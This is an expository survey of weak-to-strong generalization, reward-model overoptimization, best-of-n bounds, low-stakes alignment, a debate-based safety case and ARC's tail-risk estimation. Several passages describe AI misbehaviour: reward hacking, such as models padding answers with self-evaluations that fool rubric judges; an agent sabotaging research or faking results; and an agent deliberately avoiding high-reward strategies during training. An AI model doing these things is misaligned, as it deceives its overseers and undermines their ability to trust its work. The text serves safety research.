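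Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, plants answers in nearly the same way as a cryptographer. A language model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. In one type of task, the solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output, which means inverting a function. If the program computed a good cryptographic hash, the task would be correctly posed and easy to check but practically impossible to solve. Training discourages such tasks by rewarding the model that writes the tasks only when the solver succeeds sometimes but not always. The model therefore learns to write problems near the solver's current ability, and the hardest planted instances contribute little to training even though the system knows their answers.

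## What a student learns where weak labels are unreliable

A supervisor who has to label every input will get some of them wrong, and will err more on some kinds of input than on others. Suppose the supervisor errs on input x with probability e(x). Write the correct answer y(x) as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and write the supervisor's label the same way. The average label on x is then

$$(1-e(x))\,y(x) \;-\; e(x)\,y(x) \;=\; (1-2e(x))\,y(x).$$

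The correct answer therefore has weight 1 − 2e(x) in the average label. This weight is 1 where the supervisor never errs, 0 where it guesses at random, and negative where it is usually wrong.

The same weight determines what training rewards. If a student f also answers +1 or −1, then its share of matches with the labels minus its share of mismatches is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot \text{label}(x)\big] \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\,(1-2e(x))\,f(x)\,y(x),$$

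where f(x)y(x) is +1 if the student is right and −1 if it is wrong. Being right about x counts in proportion to D(x)(1 − 2e(x)) instead of D(x). The positive weights, scaled to add up to 1, form the *effective training distribution*. Inputs on which the supervisor guesses drop out of it, and where the supervisor is usually wrong, training rewards wrong answers.

In an invented example, the inputs fall into three groups. The student learns whichever label is more common in each group's inputs:

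| Share of inputs | Supervisor's error rate | Weight | Share of effective training distribution | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.9 | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 18% | 70% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | −0.2 | none | 40% | 0% |
| All inputs | 18% | | | 82% | 90% |

The student scores 90%, closing 8 of the 18 points (44%) between the supervisor and a perfect score. But it has learned nothing correct about the last group, where it does worse than the supervisor. More training on the same labels wouldn't help, because the student already matches 84% of them, and a student that was right about every input would match only 82%.

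Low weights also make labels less useful. The number of labels needed to find the more common answer grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. An error rate of 30% therefore requires about five times as many labels as an error rate of 5%, and an error rate of 49% requires about 2,000 times as many. Since a student rarely sees the same input twice, it has to pool labels from inputs that look alike to it.

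### Errors that form a pattern

The student in the example does well because it can't predict the supervisor's individual errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a weaker model supplying the labels always gives certain inputs the wrong label, rather than corrupting labels at random. So e(x) is always 0 or 1, and each weight is +1 or −1.

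Error rates such as 30% are then averages over inputs that the student can't tell apart. A student that can distinguish only the three groups still scores 90%. A student that can predict exactly which inputs the supervisor gets wrong can match every label, but if it does, it scores 82% and recovers none of the gap.

The supervisor who writes "unsatisfiable" after a minute's search fails produces errors of this kind. Randomizing the search doesn't change much. If the search finds an assignment for a satisfiable formula in 30% of runs, the formula's label is wrong 70% of the time and its weight is −0.4. A student that learns each formula's more common label learns whether a minute's search usually succeeds on it.

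### Small language models as supervisors

Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is

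$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

It is 1 if the weak labels work as well as correct ones, and 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some strong students did worse after training on a much weaker model's labels than with no puzzle training.

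The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. This task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements alone would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

Training a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one, improved the chess results but made little difference on the other tasks. A more successful method for language tasks was an extra *confidence loss*, which lets the student keep an opinion of its own. In place of the supervisor's probability $f_w(x)$ for "yes", the student trains towards

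$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x),$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The largest students used α = 0.75, reached gradually over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student leans towards "yes", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so training now strengthens the student's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

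The method requires the student to tend toward the correct answers before it learns the errors in the labels. It also uses knowledge of how many answers are "yes", because the rounding threshold makes exactly half of each batch "yes" to match the balanced datasets. Someone labelling formulas that nobody can solve might not know what share of them is satisfiable.

Burns and colleagues also varied the errors while keeping their number fixed. In one test, the student was a simple classifier that used a list of features, and the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of that list. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When the researchers placed the same number of errors at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they wrote the weak model's label into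 each question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell to 0.2%, or 4.6% with the confidence loss.

In the main experiments, students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than one might expect, and larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Students with much weaker supervisors still picked up some errors, and their accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

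### How a student can correct its teacher

Lang and colleagues explain when copying a supervisor's errors gives the student a worse overall fit to the supervisor's labels. Suppose each input has neighbours with the same correct answer, such as paraphrases of a film review, and the student gives neighbouring inputs the same label. If it copies a wrong label, it must also mislabel the neighbours. When the supervisor labelled many of those neighbours correctly, the student disagrees with more of the supervisor's labels by copying the error than by correcting it.

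Their theorem makes this precise for the inputs in one class, yes or no, that the supervisor has labelled. Let α be the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half. Let c measure *expansion*: every large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that the theorem considers must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and these must make up at least c times as large a share of their group. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label and fits the supervisor's labels reasonably well,

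$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the supervisor} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of inputs, the student disagrees with 10% of the supervisor's labels, and c = 0.9, then the student's error is at most 6.5%. Without expansion, the bound would be 20%, the sum of the two rates. A more general version allows students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours.

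A second theorem covers inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled, if they have enough labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues tested both effects on film reviews with a crude supervisor, which labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appears more often and abstains when the counts are equal. It mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabelled at most 4% of them in five runs. On positive reviews, where the measured expansion was much lower, the supervisor's error was 33% and the student's reached 35%. On the reviews without labels, the student's error was at most 16% for one class and 29% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

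Expansion can't make an efficient student accurate on a concept's hard core. Suppose every hard-core formula had an easily labelled neighbour with the same answer. An efficient student that was right about the easy formulas and consistent across neighbours would then be right about the hard ones too, which contradicts the definition of a hard core. So either the hard formulas lack such neighbours, or no efficient student can be consistent across neighbours. For instance, renaming a formula's variables gives many neighbours with the same answer, but they are all essentially as hard as the original.

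Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, study which training examples let a student correct its supervisor's errors. They distinguish easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The most valuable examples contain both. For example, White in a chess position might be a queen ahead and also have a piece formation that wins by force. A supervisor that only counts pieces labels the position correctly, and after many such examples the student can recognise the formation in positions where material is equal.

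Positions that contain only the hard pattern teach the student little, because the supervisor's labels for them are unreliable. If 2,000 of 100,000 positions contain both patterns, the student in effect has 2,000 examples from which to learn the hard one. Shin and colleagues find that with too few examples containing both, the student may even get worse at the easy pattern. They propose finding such examples by first using the supervisor's low confidence to identify inputs with only the hard pattern, then looking for confidently labelled inputs that resemble them.

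This requires a hard pattern that the student can compute. A winning formation in chess may be one. By definition, formulas in the hard core have no such pattern, so adding examples that overlap with them wouldn't help.

Earlier explanations of why a student does not copy its teacher assumed the student had an advantage, such as greater capacity, different regularisation or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression in which student and teacher have the same capacity and training rule. A student trained on m labelled examples can adjust its parameters in only m independent directions, so it may be unable to reproduce the teacher exactly.

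In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse two-layer networks in which wider means stronger. For one family of target functions, and under an assumption about the statistics of the features, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's about a hundredfold. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

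The distinction between random and systematic errors also appears in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another study of linear regression. According to the paper, a student can filter out much of its teacher's noise. But if the teacher's features can't express part of the target, this limits how well the student can perform, and training on the teacher's labels makes the student discard information it could have learned.

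### Labels for easy inputs only

The supervisor could also leave the hard inputs unlabelled, as an errorless heuristic does. Easy inputs then have weight 1 and hard inputs have weight 0. In the example with three groups, this would at least stop training from rewarding wrong answers in the last group. The student's behaviour there would depend on how it generalises from the other groups.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models often generalise well from easy examples to hard questions. They gave models such as Llama-2 70B either easy or hard examples, tested them on hard questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge, and measured the improvement over the same model with no examples. Easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard ones gave, even with only ten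 examples in the prompt. Easy examples could also be the better choice when hard ones had twice as many labelling errors, for example 20% instead of 10%.

The benefit shrank when the difference in difficulty was large. On university-level science questions, examples from eighth-grade science gave 74% of the improvement and examples from third-grade science gave 57%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reports that, on six benchmarks with ten levels of difficulty, generalisation from easy to hard data and from hard to easy drops significantly as the levels move further apart. Both sets of results show that the size of the gap matters, and they differ mostly in how large it must be before generalisation suffers.

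Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. This would explain why so few examples are enough, but it would make the results weak evidence about inputs for which pretraining provided no method. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

The results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models with correct labels on puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models not trained on puzzles, and sometimes slightly worse.

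Learning to judge solutions may carry over to harder problems better than learning to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels. One model learned to write solutions, and another learned to score them, including their individual steps. On a test set with all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model answered 46.0% of problems correctly by majority vote over 256 of its own solutions, and 52.5% with 1,024 solutions and votes weighted by the second model's scores. Part of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions, but the scores also helped when the number was equal. A step in a hard proof can be as simple as a step in an easy one, so the steps being scored were often familiar even when the whole problem was new.

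All these experiments need correct answers to the hard test questions, so someone must have been able to find them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar inputs

A supervisor's errors also depend on the data it was trained on. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a much stronger vision model. The photographs were of the same kind that AlexNet had been trained on. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly and the student 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was about 42%.

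Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, corrupted the photographs that the supervisor had to label. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Under the domination bound, the supervisor's record on clean photographs doesn't guarantee accuracy on corrupted ones, because corrupted photographs may be extremely rare among the clean ones.

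Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on inputs where all supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as it continues to train. They report that RAVEN outperformed other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar inputs and that, even without access to correct labels, it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor.

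Agreement among supervisors is good evidence only if they fail on different inputs. Five search programs that answer "unsatisfiable" when they run out of time will all mislabel a satisfiable formula that none of them can solve in time. For a hard concept this could happen often, because no efficient program of a given size can reliably label the formulas in the hard core.

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes the central problem as identifying which weak labels are correct, and notes that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt training on unfamiliar inputs. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not at 70% to 80%. Selecting confident labels also shifts the effective training distribution further towards inputs that the supervisor already handles.

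### Concepts that fit the same labels

Performance gap recovered often can't be measured for an intractable concept. Calculating it requires the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model, all measured against correct labels, which are unavailable for formulas that nobody can solve. Planted formulas have known answers, but they come from an easier task.

Even a PGR of 100% wouldn't show that the student had learned the concept. If every available model guesses on a hard core of 10% of inputs, the ceiling accuracy could be 95%. A weakly supervised student that also reached 95% would have a PGR of 100% but would still be guessing on the hard core.

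The labels themselves leave open which concept the student should learn. The table compares satisfiability with two concepts that depend on how long a search runs:

| Formula | Is it satisfiable? | Does a one-minute search find an assignment? | Does a 1,000-minute search find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and satisfiable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small and unsatisfiable | No | No | No |
| Large, with an assignment that takes an hour to find | Yes | No | Yes |
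| Large, with an assignment that takes years to find | Yes | No | No |
| Large and unsatisfiable | No | No | No |

If the supervisor labels only small formulas, all three concepts fit the labels, and so does any other rule that is correct on small formulas. Even 100 unlabelled formulas can be labelled in $2^{100}$ ways, and the student's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If the supervisor instead writes "unsatisfiable" whenever a one-minute search fails, only the second concept fits every label.

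The optimistic view is that the intended concept will often be the simplest one that fits the labels. A definition of what a one-minute search finds must include the search program and its time limit, while a definition of satisfiability needs neither. Burns and colleagues similarly hope that a strong language model already represents the concepts people care about. In one of their experiments, training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal activations. A simple classifier using these activations was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% before the training and 82% for a model trained on correct labels throughout. But the classifier itself had to be trained on correct labels.

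However, "what the supervisor would say" may be even simpler for the student to learn. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this worry in 2022, using the term *human simulator* for a model that predicts what a person would answer instead of giving its own best answer. Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments may understate the problem. A future model will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's errors. Their students' pretraining data may also have included many of the tasks, with answers written by people more capable than the weak supervisor.

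The worry is stronger for intractable concepts. Being able to state such a concept isn't enough to decide whether it applies, so the fair comparison is between procedures the student can run. Copying the supervisor's one-minute search takes about a minute of computation and fits every label the supervisor gives. A student with more time can at best run something like the 1,000-minute search. Where that search succeeds and the supervisor's failed, training on the supervisor's labels penalizes the correct answer.

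Abstention removes that penalty, but the student's answers on large formulas still depend on its bias. We can test some of these answers by planting a satisfying assignment in a large formula. If a one-minute search misses the assignment and the student answers "satisfiable", the student isn't copying the supervisor on that formula. We also need similar-looking unsatisfiable formulas, since otherwise a student that calls every large formula satisfiable would pass. Such formulas with known labels are harder to obtain.

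## When correctness on a distribution is enough for oversight

Suppose tests show that a student errs on a fraction ε of inputs from a distribution D, and the student is then used on inputs from another distribution D′. If no input is more than C times as likely under D′ as under D, then by Levin's domination argument the student's error rate in use is at most Cε. This bound holds however hard the concept is and whichever inputs the student gets wrong. So a student that guesses on the concept's hard core can still be reliable in use, as long as hard-core inputs aren't much more common there than in the tests.

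The error rate ε has to be measured on inputs that were not used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge, a language model that grades other models' work. Its developers tuned it on 15 software directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full suite of 54 repositories it matched them 51.9% of the time.

### Picking the best of n outputs

People often use a learned score to choose between outputs as well as grade them. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores each prompt and answer together as one instance. The user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Even if the score is accurate on the model's ordinary answers, the answers users see come from a different distribution.

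Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each answer under this procedure. Let a be the probability that a random answer scores at most as high as y, and b the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, a − b is the probability that the model writes y in a single attempt. The procedure returns y exactly when all n answers score at most as high as y but not all of them score lower, so

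$$\Pr[\text{best of } n \text{ is } y] \;=\; a^n - b^n \;=\; (a-b)\,(a^{n-1} + a^{n-2}b + \dots + b^{n-1}) \;\le\; n\,(a-b).$$

The last step holds because each of the n terms in the second bracket is at most 1. C is at most n whatever the score is.

Now suppose that the score badly overrates one answer in 10,000. With n = 1,000, up to 10% of the answers that users see could be overrated ones. The worst case comes close to this limit. If overrated answers always outrank the others, the user sees one whenever at least one appears among the n:

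| Answers per prompt (n) | Limit from the transfer bound | Share of overrated answers if they always rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

If the score's mistakes were unrelated to rank, the share would stay at one in 10,000 for every n. But picking the top score tends to favour overrated answers, because their scores are too high.

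One remedy is to pick less strictly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a rule that chooses among the n answers at random but favours higher scores. If an answer's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{s \cdot \text{score}}$ and scores differ by at most R, then C is at most

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-sR}}.$$

For n = 1,000 and sR = 3 this is about 20, which lowers the limit in the example from 10% to 0.2%. But good answers with high scores also win less often, and the paper shows that for each n some intermediate strictness balances the two effects. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary best-of-n can be optimal with the right n if the original model writes good answers often enough, but that for large n it suffers from *reward hacking*, where pushing up an imperfect score makes the outputs worse.

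### Reinforcement learning and over-optimised scores

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each update starts from the model the previous update produced, so the increases multiply. An answer whose probability rises by 5% per update is about 17,000 times as likely after 200 updates and 300 million times as likely after 400. With enough training, the increase can exceed any fixed C. An answer that the original model would have written once in a billion attempts can become the trained model's usual answer.

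Developers often limit this with a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the original model, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result of training with such a penalty. In that result, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. This limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05, so with ε = 1/10,000 the transfer bound guarantees nothing in either case.

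A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C either, because KL divergence is an average and C is a maximum. Suppose training moves 1% of the probability to an answer that used to appear once in a billion attempts. That answer is now 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that picking the better of two answers can produce.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results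 with the gold one.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score that the language model was optimising kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their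 settings.

If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher scores would still raise true quality, only by less than the scores suggest. The gold score fell instead, so either the noise doesn't fit that description or the errors are systematic. Whether errors were random or systematic also determined how much a student could improve on its weak supervisor.

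*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same problem in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and shows that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

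Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns rubrics, which developers use for open-ended tasks with no automatic check. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total is the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that learned to add long evaluations of their own work, which fooled the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models' answers had a mean rubric score of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 when a language model regraded them. For 41.2% of prompts at one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score no longer distinguished those answers.

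Scores may drop on regrading partly because the second grader is stricter. To account for this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A fixed difference in strictness shifts one judge's scores by a constant, so it can't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. However, the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth, and both judges could miss the same errors.

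*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias term while true quality stagnates or falls. Two proposed remedies do not put a limit on C. *Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, which makes any one rubric harder to exploit, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training starts.

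### When single errors are cheap

The transfer bound treats the student as fixed once training ends. If training continues on the inputs that arise in use, a change in those inputs causes errors only until the student adapts. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, argues that average correctness is then enough, provided that no small set of decisions matters much. This also requires that AI systems can't corrupt the training process or seize control faster than people can retrain them.

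He makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before training takes account of a new one, and T the total number of decisions. A system meets the low-stakes goal if its total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, is at most of order

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on the total loss is $1 million for a million decisions, or $1 per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The total loss can keep growing while the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

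The argument splits the total loss into one term per decision. Each term is the difference between what the system did and what the intended system would have done, assuming that every later decision is as intended. Training on these differences is an online learning problem, in which inputs arrive one at a time. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), the total loss of gradient descent over $T$ inputs provably exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most order $\sqrt{T}$.

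Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano replies that if gradient descent can't find the best network, this also limits any well-behaved system that people could have trained instead. The loss should therefore be compared with that of the best system training can find, and he considers a similar bound plausible for that comparison. He presents this as a heuristic argument.

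The bound also assumes a perfect training objective, and this assumption is a much bigger problem for intractable concepts. If a supervisor labels a satisfiable formula "unsatisfiable" whenever a one-minute search fails, further training on fresh formulas repeats the mistake. Christiano set out the low-stakes case to separate finding a good objective from making a system robust. He doesn't regard low stakes as safe, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a situation can get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which looks serious.

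### A safety case based on debate

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried to turn the low-stakes argument into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Its developers train it through debate, where two copies of a model argue about an answer before a judge. The safety case needs four claims:

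1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers to at most a share ε′ of questions.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Allowing for errors in the objective adds a term to Christiano's bound, which becomes of order

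$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T} \;+\; \rho\, \varepsilon'\, T.$$

With the earlier numbers and ε′ = 1/1,000, the new term is $10,000 for a million decisions. But it grows in proportion to T and overtakes the first term at 10 billion decisions. The average loss per decision levels off at one cent instead of shrinking to zero. That may be acceptable when the worst possible mistake costs $10. If one mistake could cost $10 billion, the same error rate would allow an average loss of $10 million per decision.

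The proposal confines the agent to an offline datacentre to keep the worst mistake small. Researchers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns a paper. They then reset the datacentre so that the agent can't build on earlier sabotage. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the researchers use the paper only if it passes every time.

The fourth claim then depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 20 in a single run of 1,000 actions, and 0.1% of all actions are bad, so the average run has one. If errors were independent, fewer than one in a billion billion runs would contain 20. But an agent that takes 20 bad actions in 5% of runs and none in the rest has the same average error rate, and its sabotage succeeds in that 5%. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect,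 and they note that their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

Claim 2 depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, so Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic ones. They suggest measuring these in fields such as mathematics, where correct answers are available, but concede that the results may not carry over to other fields. Like an errorless heuristic, the protocol they have in mind gives no answer to some questions, namely those where small changes in the judges' probabilities would change the outcome.

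Claim 1 could fail because an agent could deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows how to rule this out. Doing so would require evidence that the agent isn't passing up rewards, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for obtaining it. They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. They also think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not operate in low-stakes settings, where claims 3 and 4 have a chance of holding.

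### When one error is costly

If a single error could be disastrous, the error rate has to be extremely low, and testing can't easily confirm that. Suppose a system passes N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. So we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

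Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. Limiting the expected number of failures in that many uses to one would take about 30 million failure-free tests on the same distribution, each with a reliable verdict. If people use the system to write 1,000 answers and a learned score to pick the best, the transfer bound multiplies the 0.03% limit by 1,000, so the chosen answer could fail up to 30% of the time.

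The distribution of inputs in use may also change in response to the system. Users of language models search for prompts that get past the safeguards, and an opponent trained against superhuman Go programs steered games into rare positions where the programs lost. A capable system can also influence its own inputs. A research agent, for example, chooses the experiments whose results it must then interpret. If a system creates situations that the tests never covered, no finite C exists. A network can match a sound one on every input that a tester finds and still differ from it elsewhere.

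### Estimating failures without finding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is looking for ways to estimate how often a network fails without having to find an input that makes it fail. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. The aim is to estimate the probability that an input from a given distribution leads to a flag, even when billions of samples would produce no flags.

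The estimate comes from the network's internal structure. Suppose the detector raises a flag only when 20 separate features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

Sampling can estimate a probability of 1%, but not one as small as $10^{-40}$. A method that instead calculates the probability from the network's features has to track how those features depend on each other, since they may be correlated. One version approximates the activations in each layer with a normal distribution and calculates how the next layer changes its mean and correlations. Testers could then specify a broad range of suspicious inputs instead of individual examples, and developers could train the network to lower the estimated risk over the whole range.

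ARC describes a simple way for this to go wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that goes layer by layer loses track of where the first result came from. It treats the two results as independent coin tosses and predicts agreement half the time. In ARC's experiments at the time of publication, its methods didn't beat importance sampling, which samples suspicious inputs more often and corrects for the oversampling.

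Producing accurate estimates for every network is infeasible because it would require solving problems at least as hard as satisfiability. ARC's example of what may still be possible is estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a formula. For a formula with three clauses of three literals each, treating the clauses as independent gives $(7/8)^3 \approx 67\%$. The actual share for ARC's five-variable formula is 62.5%, or 20 of 32 assignments. Accounting for how often each variable appears with and without a negation can improve the estimate.

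These estimates resemble Kosoy's best efficient estimates. Suppose half the formulas from some source are unsatisfiable, the other half have exactly one satisfying assignment, and no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds apart. If each formula has N possible assignments, a sensible estimate of the fraction that satisfy it is 1/(2N), although this is wrong for every formula.

That estimate is sensible only for formulas picked at random from the source. Training selects a network's weights, so treating them as random could badly underestimate the risk. ARC hopes to start from the estimate for a random network and revise it using the same information that training used to produce the weights. The revised estimate only needs to be accurate enough to distinguish a network that sometimes chooses to cause harm from one that doesn't.

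A later post by one of its researchers, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports progress on random networks. For one simple type of network with normally distributed inputs, an algorithm that reads the weights estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. Extending this to trained networks would require detecting structure as training adds it, and the post says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this. Realistic input distributions are another open problem. The post accepts learning them from samples, on the grounds that training has optimised the network to look good to testers but nothing has optimised the outside world that way.

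### Rare states and overlooked errors

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much work people and AI systems must do to agree on the value of an objective. In one construction, two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, and the agents learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. Nayebi proves that they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start exchanging messages. If the difference concerns a state with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples. In a task with D possible states, ν can be as small as about $e^{-D}$, so 50 states can require around $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples.

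Nayebi concludes that sampling systematically under-covers rare states with high losses, and that reward hacking is therefore "globally inevitable" in large task spaces. His proof shows only that some tasks have this property, not that every large task does. He recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the task space that matter most for safety instead of covering it evenly, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

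Testing dangerous inputs far more often than they occur can work well if they are easy to recognise, such as commands that delete data or requests about pathogens. It lowers C for exactly the inputs where errors do the most harm. It helps less if a hard concept determines which inputs are dangerous, because no efficient test can pick out the concept's hard core.

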